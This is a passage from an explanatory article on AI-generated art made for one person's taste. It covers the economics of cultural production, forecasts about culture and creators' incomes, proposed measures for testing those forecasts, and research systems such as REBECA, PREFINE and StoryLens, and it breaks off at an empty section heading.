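# AI-generated art made on demand for one person's taste, and what it could do to culture and creative work

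## What personalised generated art is, and how culture has been paid for until now

A personalised generated work is a text, image, song, video or game that a generative model makes for one person's taste when that person wants it. A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in a large collection of existing works and produces new works that follow them. A parent can have a bedtime story about their own child and dog, and a listener can have a song in a style that no band plays. Until now, most cultural works have been made once, often at great expense, and then sold to as many people as would buy them. Commissions such as painted portraits were the exception, and few people could afford them.

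*Will the Infinite Loom Displace the Celestial Jukebox?*, an essay from the law firm Perkins Coie, compares two ways of supplying art. The "celestial jukebox" is the legal scholar Paul Goldstein's 1994 phrase for a service that streams any existing work on demand, which is roughly what Spotify and Netflix became. The "infinite loom" makes a new work for each user. In the essay's example, a listener who loves klezmer-influenced rap with Beach Boys harmonies and a ukulele solo gets a song with exactly that. If the listener then decides a bassoon would be better than the ukulele, the loom makes that version too, whether or not anyone else would like it.

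People often confuse personalised generated art with personalised choice. A recommender system is software that predicts which works in a service's catalogue, its stock of finished works, a given user will like and shows those first. It personalises the selection without changing the works themselves. When nothing in the catalogue fits, the user gets the closest match, and the taste mismatch is the gap between that work and what the user would have liked best. In *Recommendation as Generation* (2026), Cheng, Wang and colleagues, engineers at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, complain that a recommender can only retrieve the best video available, even when a user's interests lie outside the pool.

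Not every AI-made work is personal. A producer who generates a thousand piano tracks and uploads them to a streaming service has cheaply added a thousand ordinary items to the catalogue. Peukert, in *Data-Driven Culture, Artificial Intelligence and Machine Creativity*, imagines Spotify's own algorithms composing the background music for playlists such as "Peaceful Piano". Every listener to that playlist would hear the same tracks, which would compete with human pianists' work in the catalogue. Someone listening to a personalised generated work, by contrast, is not choosing from the catalogue at all.

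Some human works are made with AI tools, as when a novelist asks a model for plot ideas or an editor uses one to clean up a soundtrack. A person still decides what the work should be and releases it to the public. Economists who model these markets tend to set such cases aside. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) treats creators who use AI as an assistant separately from its "GenAI creators", who spend no effort, because fitting a model's output to one's own vision takes effort. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models consumers who choose between buying a creator's work and prompting an AI for one, and it also leaves out tools that only lower creators' costs. The difference between AI-assisted work and personalised generated art is a matter of degree, since someone who spends an evening reworking a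 generated song has become something like its author, even if they never release it.

### Asking for a work and being served one

A personalised generated work can be made with or without a request from the user. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the technical research, separates two kinds of input. Instructions are what the user asks for, in words or otherwise. "Personalized contexts" are what the system already knows about the user, such as a profile, past writing, clicks, likes and purchases. A user who types a request relies mainly on instructions and has to put in prompting effort, the time and trouble it takes to get the wanted work out of the model. A system can also work from the contexts alone and produce something nobody requested. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) presents a system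 that learns from the images a user has liked and generates new ones without a prompt.

The large platforms are interested in showing people generated works they haven't asked for. On Meta's earnings call in January 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its apps would soon have an AI able to pick content for the user "or even generate great personalized content for you". Kuaishou has already tested a system that predicts a user's interests, turns the prediction into a script and uses a team of AI agents to produce the video. The company tried it on advertisements, on a platform with over 400 million daily users, and Cheng and colleagues report up to 1.87% more advertising revenue than from the company's existing strong recommender. This is good evidence that a firm can run such a system at scale, but weak evidence about art, because people don't generally open an app to see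 adverts and the test measured revenue rather than enjoyment.

The same system shows that the categories overlap. Generating a new video for every request would cost too much, so Kuaishou stores results and indexes them by the codes that represent users' interests. If two users' predicted interests get the same codes, presumably both can see the same video, and the stored videos begin to form a catalogue. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) says more generally that the line between selecting existing items and creating new ones is blurring.

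### Why a film has to please millions

The older arrangement follows from some simple arithmetic. Let F be the fixed cost of a work, meaning the cost of making the first copy, which does not depend on how many people use it. Let c be the cost of each further copy and n the number of users. Then the cost per user is

F/n + c

Leaving aside the cost of serving each viewer, a film that costs $100 million to make costs $2 per viewer if 50 million people watch it and $10,000 per viewer if 10,000 do. The $100 million is realistic. Waldfogel (2017), in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age*, gives $106 million as the average cost of a major-studio film in 2007, the last year for which the studios' trade association released the figure. He also cites an industry estimate of $1 million for bringing a new artist's album to market in the traditional way.

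If each user would pay at most v, the maker breaks even only if n(v − c) is at least F. At $10 per person, the film needs 10 million viewers and the album 100,000 buyers. Ten thousand enthusiasts who would each pay $50 for a film about their own obsession can raise only $500,000, so nobody makes them a $100 million film. They watch films made for the larger audience instead, even though those films suit them less well. Waldfogel cites estimates that only about 5 to 10 percent of new creative products earn back their costs. The hits therefore have to pay for the flops as well, which gives studios even more reason to prefer projects that might please nearly everyone.

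A work generated for one person has no F of this kind to spread. The user pays g for each attempt, including any they discard, and spends some effort on prompting. The work is worth making whenever its one user values it at more than that money and effort combined. This condition doesn't depend on n, so ten thousand enthusiasts no longer have to go without because there are too few of them.

People with niche tastes therefore gain first. If 50 million people watch a $100 million film, it costs $2 per viewer, so a generated film could save at most $2 each, and the existing film already suits most of them. If only 10,000 people would watch it, it costs $10,000 per viewer, so in practice their choice is between a generated film and no film.

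Training a model has a very large fixed cost, but its owner can spread it over every work the model makes, whereas a studio has to recover a film's cost from that film's audience. The size of g also varies by medium. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) treats the marginal cost of generation as negligible beside human effort, which is reasonable for a poem but less so for video, as Kuaishou's store of reusable results suggests. The comparison also assumes that the generated work is good enough to be worth having, which needs separate evidence.

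### Why a few stars earn most of the money

Cheap copying affects artists' incomes as well as people's taste. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen traced stardom to two facts: artists differ in talent, and technology can reproduce a performance almost perfectly. Before recording, singers of every level found audiences because the best could reach only the people in the hall. With cheap recordings, every listener can hear the best singer, and small differences in talent become huge differences in income.

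In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) restates a rival theory that he first published in 1985. He argues that many artists have the talent to be stars, and that a few become stars because people enjoy art more when they know more about it. People build up this knowledge, which economists call consumption capital, by experiencing the art, talking about it with friends and reading about it. Talking and reading about an artist are much easier when the artist is popular, so people prefer to consume what others consume. An artist who gets slightly ahead through luck or publicity therefore attracts more people, and the lead keeps growing.

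An example that Adler adapts from Lex Borghans and Loek Groot shows why talent and free copying alone do not make an artist rich. Two consumers value artist A's work at $1 and artist B's at $2. Without copying, A sells to one of them for $1 and B sells to the other for $2. If copying is free, B would like to sell to both at $1.50, which would leave each consumer 50 cents better off. But A can win both customers by cutting the price to 25 cents, which leaves each of them 75 cents better off. Competition pushes B's price down to $1, so B's two sales bring in $2, the same as before. Something else must keep the audience with the star even when a rival's discount fully makes up for the difference in talent, and Adler argues that it is popularity itself.

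The two theories have different implications for generated art, though neither man was writing about it. If Rosen is right, stars keep their audiences by being better, and a generator that was good enough and cheap enough could take those audiences away. If Adler is right, part of what a fan enjoys is that other people know the songs. A song made for one listener lacks this, however good it is. The listener can still get to know it by replaying it, but there are no reviews to read and no friends who have heard it. Adler describes the extreme case: "If every consumer patronized a different artist there would be no common culture."

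### Where the money went as the technology changed

Recording shifted music income from performances to copies. Record companies and the artists they chose to record could earn from people who had never heard the singer live, and, as Perkins Coie notes, the rights to reproduce and distribute copies became a huge source of revenue.

Broadcasting gave audiences music and drama free at the point of use, with advertisers paying much of the bill. It also made airtime the scarce resource. Until about 1990, the three American television networks together had room for about 25 new series a year, and Waldfogel estimates that traditional radio gives broad exposure to about 300 artists a year. Whoever controlled that airtime strongly influenced who earned a living.

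Digital distribution first reduced revenue. The file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, and by the time Waldfogel wrote, American recorded-music revenue had fallen by more than half. But the same technology also cut the fixed cost of producing and releasing a work. An artist could record on a laptop and put a song on iTunes for about $10. One database shows new songs rising from about 50,000 in 1988 to almost 350,000 in 2007, and new self-published books rose from about 85,000 in 2008 to almost 400,000 in 2012. Streaming then replaced the sale of single works with a flat fee for the whole catalogue. A musician's income now depends on payments per play, and recordings serve partly as advertisements for concerts.

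Publishers and labels would have turned down most of the extra works. Waldfogel argues that this did not make them inferior, because nobody can predict well what will succeed. When cheaper production allows more works to be made, some of the unpromising ones become hits. Independent labels' share of top-selling American albums rose from about 12 to 35 percent between 2000 and 2010. Waldfogel calls the resulting gain to consumers the "random long tail", and for music he and Luis Aguiar estimated it at about 20 times the gain from stocking more obscure titles. *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (2022), by Waldfogel, puts the ratio at about 13 for television, 9 for books and 4 for films.

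The gains from digitisation in the 2000s depended on sharing. A surprisingly good song by an unknown musician benefited millions of people because they could all find it. If a model makes an equally good song for one listener, only that listener benefits unless they pass it on. Digitisation made the first copy of a work cheap to produce, but each work still went out to many people. Personalised generation changes that too, so those earlier gains are an uncertain guide to its effects.

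The record was less encouraging for creators. In American tax data, Waldfogel found that the number of self-employed people in the creative industries rose from about half a million in 1997 to a million in 2016. Their total earnings rose more slowly, from about $16 billion to $24 billion, so average earnings fell from $30,000 to about $24,000. The average may have fallen because many newcomers arrived and earned little, so it doesn't show that the typical working artist's pay fell by a fifth. Separate survey data fit this explanation, since earnings at the middle and top of each creative occupation held steady while those at the bottom dropped. Waldfogel calls this evidence suggestive, and leaves open whether creative work itself has come to pay less or the mix of people doing it has changed.

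So consumers gained a lot from digitisation while the average creator's earnings fell, and neither result could have been inferred from the other. Personalised generated works likewise raise three questions that need separate answers. The first is how often people will choose a generated work over one by a human creator, and for which purposes. The second is what creators will earn, which depends on who pays them and for what, as well as on how many people still want their work. The third is what people will have in common. Peukert asked whether culture that firms engineer from data about taste would converge or its niches would deepen, and under what circumstances. That question matters considerably more when a machine can make a work for one person.

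## What has been predicted, and how the predictions can be tested

Forecasters have confidently answered all three questions, some before the tools could produce much worth having. Their forecasts sound alike but describe different behaviour, so evidence for one can count against another. Some forecasters expect people to make art for fun, others expect them to order it as they would a meal, and others expect them to watch whatever an app generates for them.

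### Making art for the fun of it

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, expects most of the art that people make with AI to have no audience except its maker. In *An Audience of One*, on his site The Technium, he says he typically spends 30 minutes to an hour on a picture in the image generator Midjourney. He finds little joy in letting the AI do everything, but working with it "feels like real creation". He reasons that as finishing a work gets easier, people will no longer need an audience to justify the effort. They will make things for the same reason they walk in a garden, and their private notebooks will grow to include whole novels and feature films. He expects a few of these works to become hits.

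Kelly points out that AI tools generate roughly 50 million images a day and that people share very few of them. But the number of works is a poor guide to how much culture has changed. The media theorist Lev Manovich observes in *The Future of Art?* that people take endless photos on their phones and often never look at them again. Most phone photos therefore already have an audience of one or none, and people still watch films. Kelly's forecast could prove right about the number of works while what people watch or listen to barely changes.

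Mikey Shulman, the chief executive of Suno, whose program generates whole songs from a short description, makes a similar prediction about music, and his company would benefit if he is right. In Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a 2026 interview, he says that 90 percent of the people who use Suno on a given day make something, mostly with no plan to take it elsewhere. He compares this to cooking, which people enjoy even when a restaurant would give them a better meal. He says the two songs he had just made with his five-year-old mean a lot to him, though almost nobody else would want to hear them. He predicts far more "creative entertainment" of this kind in 10 or 20 years. Newsletter writer Peter Yang's interview about Suno compares personal songs to selfies.

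Shulman had earlier annoyed many musicians by saying that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music, as Mixmag's *CEO of AI music app Suno criticised* reported. WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026) reports that he has since said he wishes he had put it differently. Kelly, by contrast, thinks the effort is part of the pleasure. If Kelly is right, a tool that removes nearly all the prompting effort also removes much of the reason to use it. If the effort was mostly an obstacle, easier tools should keep attracting more people.

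Manovich doubts that the pleasure of making art is enough to keep people doing it. He writes that few people now draw, sing or play an instrument, and that modern societies have let go of other practices people found sustaining, including religion. He thinks making art could become marginal in fifty or seventy years. But his own example of photography is evidence against this. There were far fewer amateur photographers until phones had cameras that did nearly everything automatically, and now almost everybody takes pictures. Shulman expects roughly the same to happen with songs.

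### Ordering a film, or being shown one

*Entertainment v culture*, a 2020 essay in Monash Lens, describes someone who comes home from work and designs a film. The viewer picks the genre, length, director, main characters and some plot devices from lists, casts licensed digital copies of stars or of friends, and waits about five minutes. The essay's argument is based on the fixed costs of making films. A streaming service can please more people by making each film appeal more widely or by making more kinds of film, and both are expensive. If generating films became cheap enough, the service could make "7.6 billion individual blockbusters" instead.

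The essay is a warning as much as a forecast. In its scenario, the plots come to seem formulaic, and the viewer feels unfulfilled without knowing why. It argues that people who never meet anything they dislike lose the ability to judge. The scenario is less solitary than the slogan suggests, though, since viewers enjoy watching with the friends who star in the film.

Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame*, made a similar forecast in April 2023. He imagined having a rough day and asking a streaming service to make a romantic comedy starring his avatar and Marilyn Monroe's, and he expected a fully AI-generated film within two years. Three years later, Landymore (2026), in *Three Years Ago Today*, found that neither had happened. Google took a small step in that direction in April 2026, when DelGaudio and Chaula (2026), in *Enjoy new ways to create, search and stream on Google TV*, announced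 tools for making "playful images and videos" on the television. MediaVillage's *How AI Is Flipping the Script* predicts television made "about us", based on Showrunner, a Fable Studios system that turns a prompt or a selfie into an animated episode.

Mark Zuckerberg expects AI content to reach people through their feeds without their having to request it. In October 2024 he told investors that Meta would add "a whole new category of content" to its feeds, made, summarised or assembled by AI (Hays, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg says a lot more AI generated content is coming*). In July 2026 he described AI content as a coming third source for Instagram, beside friends and creators (Benzinga, 2026). He expects AI to bring the next format because feeds moved from text to photos when phones got cameras, and to video when networks got faster (Briefly, *Mark Zuckerberg is all-in on AI as the new social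 media*). Much of this content need not be made for one person, since Instagram could show the same generated video to a million people.

Film executives have more modest plans. David Ellison, head of the film company Skydance, says AI could let a studio test 15 to 20 versions of a film, according to Barmack (2026), in *David Ellison's AI Plan*. This would help the studio find the version that pleases the most people, rather than give each viewer a different film. Fortune (2026) reported that Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast and at half the usual cost. If each viewer brings in $10, halving the cost of a $100 million film would cut the audience it needs from ten million to five million. More kinds of film could then cover their costs, but each would still have to please five million people. Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos calls AI a tool for creators that won't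 replace the human element of storytelling, in What's on Netflix's *Netflix Co-CEO Ted Sarandos Talks AI*.

### Whether anything would remain in common

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast about shared culture in October 2022. Facebook researchers had just presented Make-A-Video, a system that turned short descriptions into short clips. In his newsletter, *Import AI 304* (2022), Clark argued that longer and more varied videos needed only more data and bigger networks. He predicted that everyone would then be able to live in fantasies "that can be made arbitrarily specific" and would lose some of their grip on a shared reality. He called this "reality collapse" and imagined society breaking up into "choose-your-own adventure islands".

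Losing a shared "reality" could mean losing shared facts or shared stories. Bergstrom and West, in *Your Own Private Truman Show*, warn that generative AI could leave each person in a staged world, like the hero of the 1998 film. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* predicts that people will be unable to make good decisions together because they no longer understand the world in the same way. Both warnings are mainly about facts. Two people who have never seen the same film can still agree on who won an election, so a loss of shared stories would not by itself confirm either warning.

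The artist Agnieszka Polska imagines a viewer watching *In the Mood for Love* with a neighbour in the lead and a different ending. In her scenario, professionals would supply characters and settings, audiences would turn them into whatever they liked, and fan fiction might become the largest field of culture. She fears "a society of daydreamers", each in a private world. But two people with different versions of the film would still have a film to talk about, and shared characters and settings might survive even if most finished works were private.

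### Why people might not want it

One reason for doubt is that people like works that others know, which is how Adler explained stardom. The music companies partly agree. Andrew Sanchez, who runs Suno's smaller rival Udio, says users "really want to have an anchor to their favorite artists", and his company plans to let fans rework songs by artists who consent. Shulman, too, calls music inherently social and rejects the idea of an AI-powered Spotify. He wants friends to send each other song templates to finish, and Complete Music Update (2025) reported that he called remixing a musical idol "the ultimate form of engagement". On Music Tectonics (2026), the composer Adam Neely asks what people lose when they listen only to music they made themselves. A remix avoids some of that loss because the listener's personal version is based on a famous song.

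Many people may also not want to direct their own entertainment. Shulman's 90 percent describes people who have already opened a music-making tool that day, so it is little evidence about everyone else. A Gizmodo writer reports that most acquaintances who tried Sora, OpenAI's app for generated video, had satisfied their curiosity within a few days. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the idea that novelty explained the early interest. The objection applies to Kelly, Shulman and the Monash scenario, but not to Zuckerberg's forecast, in which the user only has to keep scrolling.

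A third group of sceptics think the forecasters misunderstand what art is for. In *The Ghost in the Vending Machine*, written a week after OpenAI first showed Sora in 2024, the journalist Sam Thielman attacks a software engineer's prediction that people will soon "rarely watch a movie in common". He sees the prediction as part of a wider Silicon Valley belief that the world will soon no longer need painters, writers or filmmakers.

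The usual argument for this position is that art connects people. A child sickened by other children's cruelty may find a novel that describes it exactly, and learn that at least one other person has seen it the same way. A model could write an equally good scene, but the child wouldn't learn that from it. The argument seems right about some art and wrong about a lot of it. Plenty of people play music as background, and people enjoy sunsets, which have no author. A person who spends hours choosing and correcting generated images also puts something of themselves into the result, much as a photographer does, but if they are the only viewer, the work doesn't connect them with anyone else. Kelly accepts this and says private art is communication with oneself.

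Some human art could disappear even if people value it and are willing to pay for it. A reader can't easily commission a novel from a stranger who has lived through the same things, because the reader usually discovers that stranger by reading the novel. Each reader depends on other readers having supported the writer first. If enough readers switch to AI-generated art, the biggest stars could keep their audiences while lesser-known artists lose the few thousand people who made their careers possible.

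### Forecasts with dates on them

Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full...* is a prediction market where people bet play money on whether AI will be able to make a good feature film from one prompt. The blogger Scott Alexander set it up, giving the example of a 120-minute crossover of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film. The market price, an estimate of the probability, was 38 percent in May 2025 and 26 percent in April 2026. By June 2026 it had risen to 32 percent, with 4,463 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. A companion market, Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality...*, sets a lower bar: a film on the level of *The Room*, which is famously bad. Its price was 68 percent in September 2024.

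Some traders took OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to close Sora as a sign that generated video isn't profitable. Others discussed whether a chain of separate AI tools would count. One trader thought it would if a person could make one film with 20 seconds of prompting and a thousand films with 20,000 seconds. That is a useful test for personalised art, because a system that needs a month of human editing per film can't make one on demand for each viewer.

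In the middle of 2026, FutureSearch judged success by the start of 2028 "very unlikely". The leading systems then produced clips of about 8 to 20 seconds. Feature-length AI films existed, including the 95-minute *Hell Grind*, but people had put them together from thousands of separate generations with heavy editing, and reviewers complained of nonsensical plots and awkward dialogue. The harder job is to keep the plot, characters and performances consistent across hundreds of shots. Clip length may matter less, since directors build ordinary films from short shots. FutureSearch allows that an AI agent might write the script and direct the other tools, so its estimate depends on how good agents become and will go out of date quickly.

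Even if the market resolves to yes, that won't show that anyone wants such films, because the system need not be open to the public and the terms set no limit on what each film may cost. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1...* (2022), comes closer to measuring demand. Forecasters predict when such a film will first top the chart of a major streaming service. In October 2025 the median forecast was June 2029, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from January 2027 to July 2038. The median had been September 2029 in December 2024, so it moved only three months earlier in ten months. But a film that tops the charts has a huge audience. It would prove that AI can make hits, and it would be evidence for cheaper mass entertainment rather than for films made for one person.

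The forecasts about creators' pay also conflict. Mixmag has reported a study's forecast that people in the music industry will lose a quarter of their income to AI by 2028. Shulman expects more good music and new kinds of stars, as happened when teenagers began making beats on laptops. The singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, who campaigns for artists' rights, told the Associated Press that AI companies had consumed musicians' work "in order to replace us". Polska thinks productions will still need a lot of skilled work, but that employers will use AI as an excuse to move jobs abroad and make them less secure.

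### Five measures

Most of these forecasts have no date, and several could survive almost any news story. Five measurements would separate them.

| Measure | Result that points to a large change | Result that points to a small one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of leisure time spent on works made for one user | Keeps growing after the tools stop being new | Settles at a few percent |
| Users who stay and pay | Departures slow down, and people pay for works they keep to themselves | Nearly everyone leaves, or those who pay mainly want to publish |
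| Whether that time replaces human works or adds to them | Time spent on human works falls | Time spent on human works holds steady |
| Real incomes of creators at each level of success | Incomes fall, especially below the top | Incomes follow their earlier trend |
| Audience overlap | People know fewer works in common | They know about as many as before |

The share of leisure time spent on personalised art is a better measure than the number of works, because someone can generate a hundred images in the time it takes to watch one film. Kelly could be right even if that share settled at two or three percent, which would make personalised art a popular hobby. For Clark to be right about islands, it would have to be closer to half. Only works made for one user should count, so time spent on a generated video that Instagram shows to everybody should count as time spent on the catalogue.

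Whether user numbers level off is a better test of whether people will stay and pay than how many leave in the first month. Suppose 100 people join a service and 30 remain after a month. If 28 of them are still there after half a year, the service has a small but loyal audience, which would support Shulman. If only 3 are, the attraction was novelty. It also matters why people pay. TechRadar's *'Great music is made by people'* described download limits that Suno announced in August 2026 to stop users flooding streaming services with songs, so some users were evidently uploading songs for others rather than only listening to them privately. A closure such as Sora's doesn't necessarily show that people lost interest, since a company may close a service that people like if each video costs too much to make.

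Replacement can be put as a fraction. Let m be the time a person spends on personalised works, and let h₀ and h₁ be the time they spend on human works without and with access to a generator. The share of the new time that comes from human works is then

(h₀ − h₁)/m

If someone spends 60 minutes a day on generated songs and their time with human works falls from 120 minutes to 105, the fraction is a quarter. A value near 1 would support Merritt's fear of replacement, and a value near 0 would fit Kelly's view. The fraction could be negative if remixing a song sends people back to the original. Researchers have to estimate h₀ from similar people without the generator, because listening habits change anyway. The estimate should also cover every medium. Shulman hopes that making songs will replace an hour of "doomscrolling", but much of what people scroll through is the work of human video makers,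 who could lose audience even if musicians don't.

Researchers need to adjust incomes for inflation and separate them by level of success, because averages like those in Waldfogel's tax data can hide which creators are earning less. If earnings held steady for stars but fell in the middle tail, that would fit the worry about artists who depend on a few thousand supporters. Steady earnings at every level would count against both Merritt and the study that Mixmag reported. If earnings fell generally, researchers would still need to compare them with those of creators whose work is harder to generate, since musicians' and writers' pay was changing before these tools existed.

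Audience overlap would test Clark's forecast most directly, but measuring it as a percentage can mislead. Suppose a person knows 40 recent works and a friend knows 10 of them. If the person then makes 60 private songs, the share of their known works that the friend also knows falls from a quarter to a tenth, although the two can still talk about the same 10 works. Clark would be right only if the number of works they both know fell.

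## How a system makes a work for one person's taste

*Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) defines the task as a function with two inputs. H is the user's recorded history, and c is the condition, meaning what the work should show:

work = f(H, c)

An ordinary image generator uses only c, so two people who type the same request get the same kind of picture. A personalised system has to work out from H what each person would like to see. It usually takes some or all of five steps: collecting signs of taste, turning them into a profile, steering generation with it, revising drafts or choosing among them, and learning from the user's reaction.

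Joan, an invented reader, reads short stories on the train home. She asks for a story about a night-bus driver who notices that one passenger has no reflection. Her request supplies c. Thousands of stories could fit that request, and the system has to find one she would enjoy.

### From ratings to a profile

The system first records a person's behaviour. A prompt or a written review can explain what someone likes and why, but the user has to write it. Clicks and listening time take no extra effort, so platforms have them in huge quantities. Spotify is building what it calls a Large Taste Model from 3.4 trillion daily signals, and plans to use it to generate audio and remixes for individual listeners, according to PYMNTS's *AI Turns Entertainment Into a Product of One*. But these signals don't show why someone clicked or listened. Someone who plays a song forty times may love it, or may be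 playing it for a child who does.

Joan's record covers four stories, with her score out of ten and a line she wrote about each. She gave 9 to a ghost story that never explains its ghost, 8 to a comedy about a parish council, 4 to a bloody murder mystery, and 3 to a family saga in which "everybody cries".

The second step turns the record into a profile that a generator can use. The profile can be plain text. A language model might use Joan's ratings to write that she dislikes sentimentality and is amused by people who react calmly to absurd events. Joan could read and correct this profile if the system let her.

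A profile can also be a set of numbers or codes. Kuaishou's advertising system describes each video with two strings of codes, one for content (such as products and topics) and one for style (such as rhythm and atmosphere). Cheng and colleagues report that it then predicts the codes that suit a given user in about a tenth of a second. Joan could not check a profile like this. Its advantage over a text profile is that the system learns the codes from all its users together, so what it learns from one person also helps it with people who behave similarly.

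### REBECA: pictures without a prompt

In *Recommendations Beyond Catalogs*, Patron, Xu and colleagues (2025) built REBECA, a system that generates images from a person's past ratings alone. They used 193,208 ratings that 210 paid online workers had given to 40,988 photographs from the website Flickr. A rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as a like.

An existing program called CLIP first converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. The researchers then add random noise to the embeddings and train REBECA's own small model to remove it. During training, the model also receives the user's identity and whether that user liked the photograph. This training takes less than ten minutes on a single graphics card. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, receives a user's identity and the label "like", and removes the noise step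 by step. The result is an embedding for a picture that the user would probably like. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, turns that embedding into a picture.

A setting called guidance controls how strongly the profile affects the result. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the user's details (ε_user) and once without them (ε_any), and combines the estimates:

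ε = ε_any + (1 + ω)(ε_user − ε_any)

The second bracket is the difference that this particular user makes, and ω sets how much the system exaggerates it. At 0, the difference is unchanged. The researchers chose 10, which multiplies it by eleven. A higher ω makes the pictures fit the predicted taste more closely but also makes them less varied, so a person who mildly likes mountain sunsets could get a great many of them. Above 10, predicted liking stopped improving and the pictures began to look less like real photographs.

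Models did all the scoring, and none of the 210 workers saw a generated picture. Patron and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a given worker would like a given image. They generated 30 images for each worker, then shuffled the images among the workers 1,000 times. Predicted liking was almost six standard deviations higher for each worker's own images than for the shuffled ones. In another test, a model captioned the images so that the researchers could compare their subjects and styles with those each worker had liked before. REBECA matched workers' preferred styles better than three versions of Stable Diffusion that had no information about the workers. On subject matter, though, it did only about as well as a detailed prompt for an attractive, realistic picture. The researchers suggest that this is because many people like the same subjects, such as cute animals and snowy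 mountains.

So REBECA does make different pictures for different people, in line with their earlier ratings. Nobody has shown that those people would like them.

### PREFINE: a simulated critic

*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025), by contrast, was tested on the people it wrote for. It uses one language model in several roles. The model first writes a story from a premise, without any information about the reader. Then, prompted to act as an expert psychologist, it writes observations about the reader's personality and taste, based on their past ratings. In the role of the reader, it turns those observations into a rubric of three to five criteria, scores the draft from 1 to 10 on each, and suggests changes. It then rewrites the story in the role of an editor. The scoring and rewriting can run for up to seven rounds.

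In the first draft of Joan's story, the passenger turns out to be the driver's dead brother, and the two forgive each other in tears. Her rubric might include an unexplained ghost, characters who keep calm, and no tearful speeches. The simulated Joan reads this draft in place of the real one and gives it 2 out of 10 for avoiding tearful speeches. In the next version, the driver asks for the fare, and the passenger pays with a coin that went out of use in 1971.

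Fourteen graduate students took part in the human test. Each rated and commented on four film synopses, which gave the system its record of their taste. Each then read new synopses for four premises, with one version from each of three methods, so every method received 56 ratings.

| Method | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Putting the student's past ratings in the prompt | 5.39 |
| Revising with a general rubric for good stories | 6.70 |
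| PREFINE, revising with a rubric for that student | 7.82 |

The gap between the last two rows is the most informative, because both methods used the same number of revisions. It suggests that a personal rubric added about 1.1 points. The effect is large, but it comes from 14 people reading synopses of a dozen or so sentences, and a full story might be harder to fit to a reader. The students also didn't read synopses written for one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from matching each reader.

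Models scored the much larger tests, which used 955 pairs of a premise and a reader's history from one dataset and 900 from another. In the first test, the judging model chose PREFINE's stories over the unpersonalised first drafts 98% of the time. But when Ueda and Takayanagi checked this model against the choices of real readers, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On average, reversing the order of the two stories changed its choice in about half of the comparisons, and the researchers threw those comparisons out. In the second test, the model GPT-4o gave PREFINE's stories an average of 7.49 and the first drafts 7.25, a far smaller gap than the students' ratings would suggest. Fourteen people are a small sample, but their ratings are better evidence of what readers like than the choices of a model that disagrees with readers more than a third of the time.

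A judge's accuracy also limits how much a system can gain by making several drafts and showing the user the one the judge picks. With two drafts, a judge that is right 63% of the time is a modest improvement on picking at random, which would be right 50% of the time. Extra drafts and revisions also cost money. Each round of PREFINE adds about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to what the model reads and 1,000 to what it writes, so seven rounds come to about 28,000 tokens for a single plot outline.

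### StoryLens: a familiar book in another version

A system can also start from an existing story. In *StoryLens*, Cui, Mei and colleagues (2026) rewrite chapters of novels to suit a reader while keeping the plot. Their system takes in the original chapter, notes on the characters and earlier events, and a profile of what the reader wants in plot, characters, language, worldview and theme. The researchers based the profiles on book reviews by 780 Goodreads users, which they summarised with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

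Gemini also wrote five versions of each chapter for different readers, and the researchers ranked the versions by how well they fitted each profile. Cui and colleagues used these rankings to train an evaluator, a smaller model that scores how well a rewrite suits a profile. If s_w is the score of the better rewrite in a pair and s_l the score of the worse one, training reduces the quantity

log(1 + e^−(s_w − s_l))

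The evaluator's training loss is close to zero when it scores the better rewrite much higher, and large when it scores the worse one higher. A third model, the writer, first learned to imitate Gemini's rewrites. It then produced several versions of the same chapter and received higher rewards for those the evaluator preferred. It lost some reward if a version was much longer or shorter than the original.

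One of their examples is a passage from *Robinson Crusoe*, rewritten for a reader interested in trade and economics. In the original, Crusoe takes supplies from the wrecked ship and values the carpenter's tools more than a shipload of gold. In the new version, the tools are "the means of production", and when the raft nearly capsizes, he risks "a catastrophic loss of equity". The events are the same, and the language fits the reader's profile. But someone who enjoys economic history may not want Crusoe to talk in financial terms, and the system can't determine from a list of interests when to leave them out.

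Ten people took part in a pilot study using eight books. Their average satisfaction was 3.43 for the original passages, 3.51 when only the style changed, and 4.27 when the rewrite also added detail from the wider story. Their ratings for faithfulness to the original fell slightly, from 4.62 to 4.41. The results support the general approach, but the researchers ran the pilot before they built their writer, so it doesn't test the finished system.

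In the main test, the system rewrote 867 chapters from 29 other novels for five made-up reader profiles, and models scored the results. The evaluator preferred the StoryLens writer in 84% of comparisons with similar-sized models and other personalisation methods. That is to be expected, since the same evaluator had supplied the rewards during training. A separate judging model gave the writer 7.78 and the model it was built from 7.68, a small gain for so much training.

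Three annotators checked the evaluator on 40 pairs of rewrites, and its preferences correlated closely with their majority view (0.89). It seems good at judging whether a chapter fits a written profile. But a profile can describe a reader inaccurately, and the main test had no real readers who could point out such errors.

### Learning from the reaction

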